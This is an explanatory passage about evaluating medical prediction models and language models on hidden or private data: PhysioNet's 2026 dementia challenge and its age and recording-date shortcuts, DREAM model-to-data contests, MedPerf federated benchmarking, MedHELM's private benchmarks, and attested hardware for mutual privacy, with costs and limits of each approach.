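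The organisers ranked only open-source entries from teams that took part in the conference where the contest ended. A company could have submitted a proprietary program and received a score, but not a ranking.

### A model that ignored the sleep recordings

The best of 246 submissions in the trial phase did not use the sleep data. It divided the patient's age by 100, output the result as the risk, and scored 81.7, where 50 is chance (Nejedly, Jurak and Plesinger, 2026, *The Age is a Strong Baseline*).

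The score was legitimate, since older people do develop dementia more often. But a doctor already knows the patient's age, so a test that rewards a model for using age doesn't show whether a night's recording adds anything. In June the PhysioNet Challenge (2026) announced new scoring rules that take age into account, updated the definition of a case and replaced the data sets.

The main official score still measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but only among patients whose ages differ by at most two years. Dividing by 100 gains almost nothing on this measure.

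A second score judges the model's yes-or-no answers. Let p be the share of patients of about that age who later received a diagnosis. The model earns:

- 1/p − 1 for a correct "yes";
- 1/(1 − p) − 1 for a correct "no";
- −1 for any wrong answer.

Suppose p is 10%. A correct "yes" earns 9 points and a correct "no" earns 0.11. A model that outputs "yes" for everyone earns 9 points on one patient in ten and loses a point on each of the other nine, so it averages zero. A model that outputs "no" for everyone also averages zero, because it earns 0.11 on each of nine patients and loses a point on the tenth. A perfect model averages exactly 1 at any age, because p × (1/p − 1) + (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p) − 1) = (1 − p) + p = 1. The organisers calculated p from the training hospitals, so giving everyone the same answer will average slightly above or below zero in a hidden hospital where diagnoses are more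 or less common.

### What the official scores measured

The organisers planned to release the test scores in late September 2026. PhysioNet's news page had listed none by 23 October, although in 2025 the organisers announced results through the contest's mailing list. The scores in teams' conference preprints come from the validation hospital.

The team that ranked first there, out of 513 entries, came from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and scored 84.7. Bao and Chatterjee (2026), in *Hierarchical Multimodal Sleep Representation Learning for Cross-Site Cognitive Impairment Prediction*, explain where the score came from. They trained a neural network on 30-second slices of each recording, then combined the slices into a representation of the whole night. Before submitting, they tested it by training on two of the three hospitals with public data and predicting the third,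 rotating through all three. The average score was 73.0. It rose to 80.3 when they added the date of the recording and an estimate of whether the patient could have had six years of follow-up. Summaries of the night's sleep raised it only to 80.4.

The recording date helps because of how the contest defines its groups. A patient counts as healthy only after six years without a diagnosis, but one diagnosed after two years counts as a case immediately. If a hospital's records end four years after a recording, that patient can count as a case but not as healthy. Recent recordings are therefore more likely to belong to cases. The organisers had shifted each patient's dates by up to a year to protect privacy, but this was evidently too little to remove a pattern that spans several years.

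Bao and Chatterjee say that this part of the model should not be read as a biomarker. It would be useless in a clinic, because every new patient's recording is recent. The shortcut also worked on the hidden hospital's data, because the organisers had defined its cases in the same way, so the test could not expose it. Hiding test data prevents developers from tailoring a model to particular patients, but it does nothing about a flaw that the training and test labels share.

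*NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of models that read brain recordings, gives a lower estimate of the signal in the contest's recordings. The models it tested scored only about 60 at detecting cognitive impairment on that data. The benchmark appeared in May, before the official phase, so this score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. The KTH team's 73.0 also shows that a model built for the task can get more out of a whole night's recording.

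### What it costs to work blind

A developer who can't see the test data can't read the mistakes. Xu, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran into several consequences of this. Xu (2026), in *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography*, reports everything the organisers returned for one entry, which amounted to seven numbers. Two of them seem to contradict each other:

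| Measure | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking patients of similar age | 74.8 | 50 is chance |
| Share of yes-or-no answers that were right | 38.2% | A model that always said "no" would be right for about 92% of the training patients |

The model ranked patients by risk reasonably well, but the cutoff it used to classify them was very poor. With a list of the patients it misclassified, Xu could have looked for the reason in an afternoon. The organisers did not return predictions for individual patients, margins of error, or separate results for men and women or for ethnic groups.

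Xu found one possible cause by rereading the code. The program used one set of names for its heart rhythm measures during training and another during testing, so it couldn't find them and filled in 0.5 for every patient. That would leave the ranking intact but could move many patients across the threshold between "no" and "yes". The program finished without an error message, so the organisers' system treated the run as a success.

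Xu could not tell which model the organisers had scored. To stay within the time limit, the program saved a simple model first, replaced it with better ones as it finished them, and returned the last one saved if time ran out. The organisers did not send back the trained model or the log of the run, so the score of 74.8 could belong to the full system or to an earlier version, and nobody can tell which of Xu's ideas worked.

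Bad labels are even harder to find. Searle and colleagues discovered the missing billing codes in MIMIC-III by comparing the codes with the notes. Suppose some patients in the readmission contest went back to a different hospital, which the first hospital's records would not show. A good model would flag these patients and lose points for it. Its developers would see only the lower score, and might even make the model worse to raise it. Only someone at the hospital could find the mistake, and staff there may have no reason to look.

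Crashes are easier to notice but slow to fix. In the PhysioNet Challenge's *Submission instructions for the 2026 Challenge* (2026), the organisers say they cannot debug code that works on a team's own computer but fails on the organisers' system. An error message can take up to three days to arrive, and at that rate a team can make about ten attempts in a month. The organisers report that every year several teams submit for the first time in the last few days and run out of time.

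The organiser pays for the computing. The full 2026 training set takes up 1.2 tebibytes, and the organisers trained every entry from scratch. If all 513 entries had used the full set, the organisers' machines would have read more than 600 tebibytes. To reduce this load, the organisers offered a smaller version of 1,103 recordings and set a time limit. To stay within the time limit, Xu's program trained on at most 1,200 of the 6,600 recordings, so the computing budget partly determined how much the model could learn.

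### Remedies, and how well they work

Crashes are the easiest problem to solve. TIRA's public sample catches many of them, and some contests add a trial run on real data. In the debugging phase of PRISMA24, a medical-imaging contest, the organisers ran each algorithm on a small number of images. They advised teams to send a first version by the end of August 2026, a month before the final deadline, and planned to run the final versions on the full hidden set in October. A trial run finds a missing file or a wrong format, but it would not have found Xu's mismatched names, because that program never crashed.

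A trial phase can uncover faults in the contest itself. The 2026 organisers asked teams to look for "quirks" in the data and scoring, and made participation in the trial a condition for prizes. The age model gave them clear evidence, four months before the final deadline, that their scoring needed to change. Teams also reported missing files, but the omissions were intentional because some recordings lacked the necessary signals. After the official release, Zhang (2026), in *Questions about EEG channel labels and demographics label distribution*, pointed out that the share of patients with cognitive impairment had changed substantially from an earlier version. But participants cannot question the labels from the two hidden hospitals, because they never see them.

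Teams can also approximate the hidden hospital by holding out each public hospital in turn, as the KTH team did. *Cross-Site Generalization in PSG-Based Cognitive Impairment Screening* (Kang and Wen, 2026) examines the limits of this method. The KTH team also ran into these limits when adding age, sex, body mass index and session identifiers improved its scores on the held-out hospitals but lowered its score on the hidden one from 84.4 to 82.8. With only three hospitals to practise on, a team can easily mistake what those three have in common for a general pattern.

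The organisers could have solved Xu's main problem, not knowing which version received the score, by returning the trained model and the training log. This would have posed almost no risk to patients, because the organisers trained the model on data that every team already had, so neither the model nor the log contained anything about the hidden hospital. Logs from the test run may contain patients' details, so someone has to read them before returning them.

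More detailed scores, such as separate results by age group or recording equipment, would also help developers see where a model fails without showing them patient records. But each extra score reveals more about the hidden data, and results for small groups raise the same disclosure problem that led N3C to hide counts below 20.

Only someone with permission to see the records can examine the individual mistakes. The Long COVID organisers did part of this job when they looked for shortcuts in the models' code and measurements. A hospital could have a doctor review the hundred patients on whom all ten readmission models were most confidently wrong. If the models all give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label may be wrong. VISCERAL's organisers had what they needed for such a check, since they held all the programs and could run them on any scan. The doctor's time costs more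 than the computing, though.

The remaining option is to release the hidden data after the contest so that anyone can study the failures, but the organiser then needs new patients for the next contest. The 2026 organisers promised only to keep their data hidden "during the Challenge". In 2025 the organisers planned a compromise, inviting teams to build on what they had learned at the conference and try again on the same hidden test set. That gave teams a second score but still didn't let them see the patients their models had got wrong.

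## Sending models to hospitals: the DREAM challenges and MedPerf

The organisers of the PhysioNet Challenge held the hidden hospitals' recordings themselves. A hospital that won't send its records to an organiser can still take part by running the teams' software behind its own firewall. Researchers call this form of EaaS "model to data". DREAM, a long-running series of biomedical prediction contests, has used it for mammograms and patient records.

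### How a model gets into the hospital

Yan (2022), in *A Model-to-data Approach for Building Accurate Machine Learning Algorithms on EHR Data*, describes a pilot at UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system in Seattle. A graduate student with no access to the records had to predict which patients would die within 180 days of their last visit. The procedure went like this:

1. The hospital converted its records to OMOP, a public standard that fixes the names of tables and columns and the codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The result covered 1.3 million patients and 22 million visits.
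2. The student wrote and debugged a program on synthetic records in the same format.
3. The student packed the program into a container and uploaded it to Synapse, a website run by Sage Bionetworks.
4. Software at the hospital fetched the container and ran it without a network connection. The program first trained on 956,212 patients, then gave each of 336,548 others a risk between 0 and 1.
5. The hospital compared these risks with its own and the state's death records, and returned a score.

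In the PhysioNet Challenge, teams could study the training recordings and only the test data was hidden, but here they never saw the training data either.

The student submitted three simple statistical models. One that used only age, sex and race scored 69.3, where random guessing scores 50. Adding five chronic diseases raised the score to 86.1, and a model that used the 1,000 most common diagnoses, drugs and procedures reached 92.1.

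Several containers failed because the synthetic records differed from the real ones in column names, data types and codes. After a crash, a member of the hospital's staff had to review the log before passing on the error message. The student couldn't estimate how much memory or time a program would need on the full records, and inefficient programs burdened the hospital's servers. The student also didn't know which codes the hospital commonly used, which made it hard to choose a model's inputs.

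Yan proposes running each container first on synthetic records in an exact copy of the hospital's computing environment. The developer can then see the whole log, since it contains nothing about real patients. The hospital should also publish a list of its common codes.

### Mammograms from two countries

The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge ran from 2016 to 2017. Teams had to estimate from a screening mammogram how likely a woman was to be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. The images came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. Both institutions required that participants never download or view the images, so the organisers kept them behind a firewall in a commercial cloud, and teams sent in software containers.

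*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 1,100 people in 126 teams took part. Thirty-one of the teams submitted a method for the final test.

| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 144,231 | 166,578 |
| Women | 85,580 | 68,008 |
| Women with a cancer diagnosis within a year | 952 | 780 |
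| Use in the contest | 50% for training, 20% for a public leaderboard, 30% for the final test | Testing only |

Each team could have at most nine entries scored on the leaderboard. In the final American test, the median team scored 61.1 and the best 85.5. When models could also use earlier mammograms and information about a woman's risk factors, the best score was only slightly higher, at 85.8.

Because a radiologist either recalls a woman for more tests or doesn't, the organisers set each algorithm's cutoff so that it found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, then compared the false alarms. The table gives false alarms per 1,000 examinations of women without cancer, calculated from the published rates.

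| | United States (85.9% of cancers found) | Sweden, first radiologist (77.1% found) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95 | 33 |
| Best single algorithm | 337 | 120 |
| Eight algorithms combined | 239 | 75 |
| Eight algorithms and the radiologist combined | 80 | 15 |

The best algorithm raised about three and a half times as many false alarms as the American radiologists. The algorithms and radiologists combined raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists alone. About 40 million American women have a mammogram each year, so Schaffter and colleagues estimate that the combination could spare more than half a million of them unnecessary tests.

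In Sweden, though, two radiologists read every mammogram. Together they found 83.9% of cancers with 15 false alarms per 1,000, and adding the algorithms raised the false alarms to 19. Schaffter and colleagues suspect that their formula for combining the verdicts was at fault. They had fitted it to American data with only one radiologist's verdict, so it probably gave too little weight to two who agreed.

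The gain in the single-radiologist setting is also theoretical, because the organisers combined the verdicts by calculation afterwards and no radiologist saw an algorithm's output before deciding. The definition of a case may have favoured the radiologists too. When a radiologist recalls a woman with cancer, she soon has a biopsy, so the cancer enters the records within the year. A cancer that only the algorithm notices may not be diagnosed for 18 months, and the contest then counts it as the algorithm's false alarm.

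Developers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the hidden training images. The images had a label for each breast but no outline of the tumour, and developers couldn't add one. Teams that had outside images with marked tumours did significantly better, and one of the leading methods was trained only on such images. The hidden training set was large, but it included only 669 women with cancer.

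The 20 best algorithms finished in almost the same order in Sweden as in the United States. The best algorithm scored higher in Sweden (90.3) than in the United States (85.8), although the contest's training images were American. Schaffter and colleagues think cancers may be easier to see in Sweden because women there go longer between screenings. The algorithms date from 2017, and researchers have since tested newer ones on mammograms as they come in. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a 2024 review, describes one such study from 2021 and 2022.

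### Predicting deaths at the University of Washington

In September 2019, UW Medicine invited anyone to work on the question from its pilot. *Evaluation of crowdsourced mortality prediction models* (Bergquist, Schaffter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 345 people registered and 25 teams produced working models.

The organisers adopted the main lesson of the pilot. Each container first ran on synthetic records in the cloud, and the team received the full log. The hospital then trained and tested the container on real records within ten hours and without graphics processors, which in practice excluded most deep learning. From this stage, teams received only performance scores, not their trained models.

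The hospital kept treating patients while teams competed on the leaderboard, and for the final test the organisers used 168,708 patients who had visited during 2019. About 1.3% of them died within 180 days of their last visit. The models trained on 942,381 other patients, whose records ended six months before the test period began. This imitates real use, in which a hospital applies a model to patients who arrive after the model is finished.

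Most models did worse on the later patients. Ten teams had scored above 90 on the leaderboard, but only three did in the final test, and the average score fell by 6.9 points. AI4Life, which had won the leaderboard with 97.9, dropped to tenth. The final winner, a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, scored 94.7. It had given recent patients more weight in training and checked its model on the most recent 15% of them.

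The hospital's records had changed in the meantime. Among patients with any recorded condition, the share with the code for a malignant prostate tumour fell from 19.5% in 2018 to 1.5% in 2019. Cancer rates don't fall that fast, so the hospital had almost certainly changed how it recorded or translated the diagnosis. The share of first-time visitors had also risen, and AI4Life's model was weaker on patients with no history. When the organisers divided the data again without the six-month gap, most models improved.

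The overall score also concealed differences between groups of patients:

- All the models were more accurate for women than for men. For nine of the 15 finalists, the evidence of a real difference was strong.
- Nearly all were most accurate for Asian patients, who made up only 8.4% of the test.
- Some models did better for white patients than for Black patients, and others the reverse, although all of them had trained on the same records.

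The last finding matters to a hospital choosing between two models with similar overall scores, because one may serve a particular group better. The organisers couldn't explain the differences, partly because they had no data on causes of death.

It is also unclear what a doctor would do with the predictions. As in the sleep contest, some of the strongest signals were things the doctor already knows, such as the patient's age or an order not to resuscitate. The winning model was still informative by a stricter measure, as about 48% of the patients it flagged died within the period, averaged over cutoffs from strict to lenient.

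Yan also reports on a follow-up COVID-19 contest, in which UW Medicine updated the records every two to five weeks. Ninety teams submitted models. For predicting which patients would need hospital care after a positive test, the best score in the first four weeks was 98.2. On later versions of the data, no model scored above 80.4. The first version was small and the top team had submitted to it many times, so the 98.2 was probably due largely to repeated attempts at the same test.

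### Many hospitals, one benchmark: MedPerf

Like MIMIC, the contests at UW Medicine drew on a single health system. In federated evaluation, several hospitals each test the same model on their own patients' data and return only scores. *An Open Natural Language Processing Development Framework for EHR-based Clinical Research* (2021) recommends this approach for software that reads clinical notes, with a central controller that sends out the containers.

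MedPerf is an open platform for doing this in any branch of medicine. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021), in *MedPerf*, set out its design. MLCommons, a non-profit best known for tests of how fast computers run AI, supports it. If several hospitals used it for the readmission contest, the steps would be these:

1. **Define the benchmark.** A group of clinicians, researchers and patient representatives chooses the clinical problem, the patients, the labelling rules and the measure of accuracy. It also supplies the programs that prepare the data and calculate the scores, and an example model with public or synthetic sample data.
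2. **Recruit hospitals.** Each hospital runs the preparation program on its notes and labels them. It then registers a hash of the dataset, a short code computed from the files. If anyone alters the files, the code no longer matches. The notes stay where they are.
3. **Recruit developers.** Each developer adapts the example model and packs the result into a container, and the benchmark group approves it.
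4. **Run the models.** The platform notifies the hospitals. At each one, an administrator downloads the model, reviews it for safety and approves the run. The model has no network connection and can reach only some of the files. The administrator then checks the scores and approves their upload.
5. **Release the results.** The platform combines the scores and shares them according to the group's policy.

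Only the scores leave the hospital, and someone there looks at them first. The platform's operator never handles the notes or the models.

MedPerf tests models at hospitals but doesn't include federated learning, in which hospitals jointly train a model. Karargyris and colleagues left training out at first because methods to keep patients' data from leaking through a trained model were still under development. A hospital gains less from testing than it would from a shared model, but testing is much easier to approve.

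Even so, the arrangement may not appeal to hospitals. Karargyris and colleagues point out that a hospital that opens its data to developers carries much of the risk, while the developer may get most of the benefit. MedPerf reduces the legal risk and the cost of licensing and transferring data, but the hospital still has to select the patients, convert the records and pay someone to label them. Testing ten models at 30 hospitals also takes 300 runs, each of which needs approval before it starts and again before the scores are released.

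As in other forms of EaaS, the developer has to hand over a copy of the model, in this case to every hospital. The hash would reveal changes to the copy but can't stop anyone from keeping it, which attested hardware is meant to prevent.

Some of MedPerf's founders had already organised FeTS, the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, in which software outlines brain tumours on scans that stay at the hospitals. Karargyris and colleagues value such contests but think they cover too little of medicine to predict how a model will perform in clinics, since each typically uses one dataset and tests one task. MedPerf's first three benchmarks covered brain tumours, chest X-rays and CT scans of the abdomen.

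MedPerf was still a prototype in 2021. By 2023, institutions in several countries had used it both in the cloud and on their own machines, according to the journal version of the 2021 paper, *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. The FeTS and AI4SafeChole consortia contributed to the journal version.

### What an average over sites hides

In MedPerf's 2021 design, the platform combines the hospitals' scores before anyone else sees them. This protects the hospitals, but the benchmark group has to decide whether to publish anything more than the average. The NLP Sandbox, a smaller project, published separate scores for each site, which show how much an average can hide.

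Tools in the NLP Sandbox had to find identifying details in clinical notes, as a hospital would before sharing them. The tools, packaged as containers, first ran on i2b2, a public collection of 514 notes, where developers could see the errors. They then ran on 433 notes at the Medical College of Wisconsin and 148 from the Mayo Clinic. Staff at the University of Washington later ran the same containers on 956 of their own notes without help from the developers.

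One of the tools was NeuroNER, a neural network that had trained on other notes from the i2b2 collection. These are its F1 scores, counted word by word:

| What it had to find | i2b2 (public) | Wisconsin | Washington | Mayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Names | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Phone numbers and other contacts | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.71 | – |
| Locations | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.56 | – |
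| ID numbers | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.38 | – |

A developer could fairly quote the average for dates, because the tool does about equally well everywhere. For locations the average is 0.65, but none of the three sites comes near it. The public collection raises the average, and a hospital that adopted the tool should expect something closer to 0.5. At Wisconsin, NeuroNER found only 40% of the words that gave away a location, so a hospital there that relied on the average would leave most of them in its notes.

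A single score for all the notes pooled together wouldn't help, because it would mostly reflect performance on Washington's notes. They contain 75% of the labelled locations, while Wisconsin's contain 3%.

An average can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong tool. Philter, the other tool in the test, uses word lists and text patterns. For names, NeuroNER averaged about 0.8 over the four sets of notes and Philter averaged 0.64. NeuroNER scored higher on three of the four sets, but on the Mayo notes Philter scored 0.83 and NeuroNER 0.61.

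That reversal may be weak evidence about the Mayo Clinic, however. To protect patients, its staff had replaced the names they detected with substitutes from a list of common English names. A tool that looks words up in lists would do well on these, and Philter found every one. The other two sites had given the tools real names, so part of the difference between sites came from how each had prepared its notes.

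### Why every site has to format and label alike

The same program can get different scores on the same notes. In its developers' own tests on the i2b2 notes, Philter found more than 96% of the identifying details, and at least 78% of what it flagged was correct. In the NLP Sandbox, on the same collection, it found 23% to 99% of the details, depending on their type, and 27% to 79% of what it flagged was correct.

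The earlier tests counted any identifying detail that Philter masked as a success, but the NLP Sandbox also required Philter to identify the type of detail correctly. Masking "Washington" as a person's name when the note meant the state had earned credit before, but now counted as both a missed location and a false alarm for a name. Philter's developer also had to split the program into separate parts for each type, and the first version left out some of its rules. Restoring more of them barely raised the scores, so Yan attributes the drop mainly to the stricter scoring.

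This problem is common among tools that remove identifying details from clinical notes. Heider and Meystre (2024), in *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*, found that the published measures and the categories of identifying detail were both hard to compare. They built software to compare six of these tools on collections of notes whose categories don't match.

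In the readmission contest, the hospitals could easily disagree about what counts as a readmission. Suppose 12 of every 100 patients return unexpectedly within 30 days and another 6 return for planned chemotherapy. If one hospital counts only the 12 and another counts all 18, a model that identified exactly the 12 unexpected returns would find 100% of readmissions at the first hospital and 67% at the second, though the patients and the predictions were the same. To someone who saw only these scores, the model would appear to fail at the second hospital.

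Differences in format cause similar problems, and they are harder to notice when the program doesn't crash. If one hospital records temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, a model will still estimate a risk for every patient. Common formats such as OMOP prevent many of these errors. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* describes one built by intensive-care researchers. They used it to train a model that predicts deaths in hospital from data on the first 24 hours of intensive care. They trained the model on patients at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and tested it on patients elsewhere. They note that the accuracy of existing models of this kind varies significantly between hospitals. If all the sites use one format, researchers can at least rule out mismatched columns as the cause.

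But a common format doesn't change what doctors write down or how each hospital translates its old codes into the new ones. UW Medicine's records were in OMOP before and after its prostate cancer code nearly disappeared.

MedPerf has every hospital run the same data preparation program, which can also test the data for quality. Such a program can find a missing column or an impossible date. Before UW's own test, its staff checked for duplicate labels and for labels that pointed to the wrong place in a note. But a program can't detect whether a hospital has labelled a planned return as a readmission, and the benchmark group can't read the notes to check. The group could ask every hospital to label the same public sample cases before the first run. If the hospitals disagreed, it could correct the instructions before scoring any models.

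## When the model is secret too: cloud contracts and attested hardware

A hospital that tests models through MedPerf or a DREAM challenge receives a working copy of each. Academic teams accept this, but the owner of a commercial language model generally won't. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) attributes this mainly to the high value of the weights, since the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Companies and governments also want to keep the weights away from people who might misuse them, and a company may let only some of its own staff handle them.

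If the hospital instead uses the model over the internet, the weights stay safe, but the model's owner can read every prompt (the text sent to the model), including any discharge notes or questions from a hidden test set.

A test can leak this way without anyone meaning to cheat, for example if a company stores prompts and later trains on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 language models.

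### Relying on a contract

The hospital can rent access to the model inside its own private section of a commercial cloud. The provider promises not to store the prompts, train on them or let employees read them. PhysioNet expects the same terms for any cloud model used on MIMIC, but warns that researchers may be unable to verify that providers comply.

A contract gives the hospital a legal claim if the provider breaks its promise, but the hospital would probably never find out. A contract also protects better against deliberate misuse than against accidents. Trask and colleagues argue that even a provider that keeps no logs could accidentally include test data in a later training run.

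A hospital can avoid the problem by testing only models it can download, but this excludes every hosted model. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a hospital in Finland replaced patients' identities with codes and moved the records to a secure offline environment, where researchers tested the models without any model's developer being able to see the records. European privacy law and the regional health authority's rules kept the researchers from publishing the records, so they released made-up samples and a description of the format. Outsiders can use these to understand the test but not to check the scores.

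### MedHELM: 14 tests that outsiders can't see

Researchers at Stanford University took the private-cloud route on a larger scale with MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed a list of tasks that a model might do in a hospital, from drafting discharge notes to scheduling appointments, and the final list has 121 tasks in 22 groups (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, *MedHELM*, 2025). The version in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), covers all 22 groups with 37 benchmarks, of which 16 are public, seven require approval and 14 are private.

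Some of the private benchmarks use records from Stanford's health system for tasks such as sorting referrals. Others came from partners abroad and include mental-health counselling in India and care plans in Nigeria. The researchers keep all these benchmarks private to protect patients and to keep the questions out of models' training data.

The team ran nine models, some through their owners' interfaces and others on local machines. It did the work in a private cloud area approved for patient data. Every model received the same instructions for a given test. If a question had a fixed answer, a program checked for a match. For longer answers, a jury of three language models rated each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

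The team then compared the models in pairs on every benchmark. DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini each won 66% of their comparisons, two versions of Claude Sonnet won 63%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.76 to 0.89 at communicating with patients but 0.53 to 0.63 at administrative work.

Stanford's private records are concentrated in the administrative tests. The researchers suggest that models may do badly there because their training included little data of this kind. If so, public tests overstate the models' abilities. But administrative tasks may also be harder, and we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

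All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is little help to a hospital choosing a model in late 2026. Most of the cost of updating it is for grading. The team estimated $805 to $1,850 per model, assuming that every answer reached the length limit. For GPT-4o mini, running the tests cost about $39 and having the jury grade the answers cost about $766.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

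*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that some of MedHELM's datasets are available only to the organisations that hold them. An outside developer can submit a model through the project's public code repository. The Stanford team runs it on the private data and posts the score, so MedHELM is also a form of EaaS. The developer can't read the questions or look for mistakes in the reference answers.

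The Stanford team found such a mistake in a benchmark built from MIMIC's radiology reports, where some reference answers contained facts from the patient's record that the models had never received. Anyone with access to MIMIC could have found this too, but only the people who hold a private dataset could find a similar fault in it.

Outsiders also can't check how the jury graded answers about private records. The team compared the jury with clinicians on 56 answers from two public benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. The 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury could be much worse than a clinician, though the researchers conclude that it can stand in for clinicians. On one benchmark, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.31, compared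 with 0.46 among the clinicians.

The three judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) were also among the nine models tested. When the team tried other combinations of judges, the best and worst models stayed the same on 12 of 13 tests, which suggests that bias in the judging did not determine which models ranked first and last.

The privacy of the 14 datasets depends on the cloud arrangements. The hosted models had to receive the private questions to answer them, so the questions stay out of future training only if the providers keep their promises.

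A hospital could avoid this dependence by running models itself. The Stanford team tried three small models on the public tests, and the models scored below 0.1 on medical calculations. The team's machines also lacked the memory for long patient histories. DeepSeek R1, which tied for first place, can be downloaded, but it needs far larger machines than most hospitals own.

### How attested hardware works

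Attested hardware lets a hospital check which software will handle its notes before sending them. Its processors encrypt data while computing and issue a signed proof of the software they run. Engineers also call them trusted execution environments or secure enclaves. They are different from data enclaves such as N3C, where people log in and work.

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk or in transit. A computer has to decrypt them to work on them, though, and at that point whoever runs the machine can read them in its memory. Attested hardware closes this gap. Suppose the hospital wants to test a company's secret model on its 10,000 hidden discharge notes:

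1. **Encrypted memory.** The hospital or the company rents a suitable machine in the cloud and starts it with software that both have agreed on. The chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything in memory. The cloud operator can't read the key, so inspecting the memory reveals nothing.
2. **Measurement.** As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes a hash, the same kind of short code that MedPerf uses to detect altered files. This covers everything from the basic start-up software to the program that runs the test.
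3. **Signed report.** The chip lists the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
4. **Verification.** The hospital and the company each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the agreed software. Each also supplies a random number that has to appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
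5. **Release of the data.** The report includes a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this machine can read. The hospital encrypts its notes this way and the company encrypts its weights. If a hash doesn't match, they send nothing.
6. **Computation.** The machine decrypts both inside its protected memory, runs the model on the notes, and sends the results to whichever party the two have agreed on.
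7. **Deletion.** The machine shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, so anything left behind is unreadable.

A matching hash confirms which software is running but not that the software is safe. For example, if the machine allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. Trask and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code and build the software so that anyone who repeats the build gets the same file and hash. A hospital without programmers could ask an auditor to repeat the build. A single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

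The company's code for running its model may also be secret, and the hospital can't safely approve a program it can't read, because the program might copy the notes out. In Trask and colleagues' solution, the company blacks out the sensitive parts of the code. Software on the machine then confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. This works because even a secret program consists of ordinary building blocks, such as adding two tables of numbers. An evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way.

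### Whom the two sides still have to trust

Attested hardware reduces the number of people who could misuse the data, but the hospital and the company still depend on several others:

| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Someone could steal the secrets behind the signatures and forge reports. The lowest layer of the chip's software is also closed, so outsiders can't rebuild it. |
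| Cloud operator | It can't read the memory alone, but could do so with the chip maker's help. |
| Authors of the software | A flaw in any layer could let data out even though every hash matches. |
| Whoever checks the report | A careless or dishonest checker could approve the wrong software. |

The chips have had flaws too. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks published in 2021, 2024 and 2025. Some are side-channel attacks, which reveal secrets through indirect evidence, such as how long a computation takes. Once a flaw is public, users can refuse any machine that runs the vulnerable version, but this doesn't help anyone whose data has already leaked.

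Running the same test on chips from two manufacturers would help with only one of these risks. It would make the score more credible, because a sceptical reader could choose which manufacturer's proof to believe. But it would also put the notes and the weights on both kinds of chip, and a flaw in either could expose them.

### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on other people's private data, organised an early trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the aim as finding out whether two organisations could agree on a computation that used secrets from both.

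GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation put its asset on its own server together with a fake version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using only the fake versions. Both organisations then read and approved the program and sent their assets to an attested machine in Microsoft's cloud.

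Writing, reviewing and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Waiting for the machine took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People took up the other 96%, even though the test they were reviewing was tiny and nothing was at stake.

The design also exposed the model's full internal structure to the researcher. That did not matter for GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the structure of a proprietary model.

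### What protection costs: Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, measured how much attested hardware slows a model down and how much it costs to use. They ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on an attested machine in Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. The machine had little memory and could not use a graphics processor, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so they compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits.

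They repeated the tests on an unprotected machine with the same number of processor cores and on a graphics processor with a less compressed version. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

| | Attested machine | Unprotected machine | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Time | 15 hours | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
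| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

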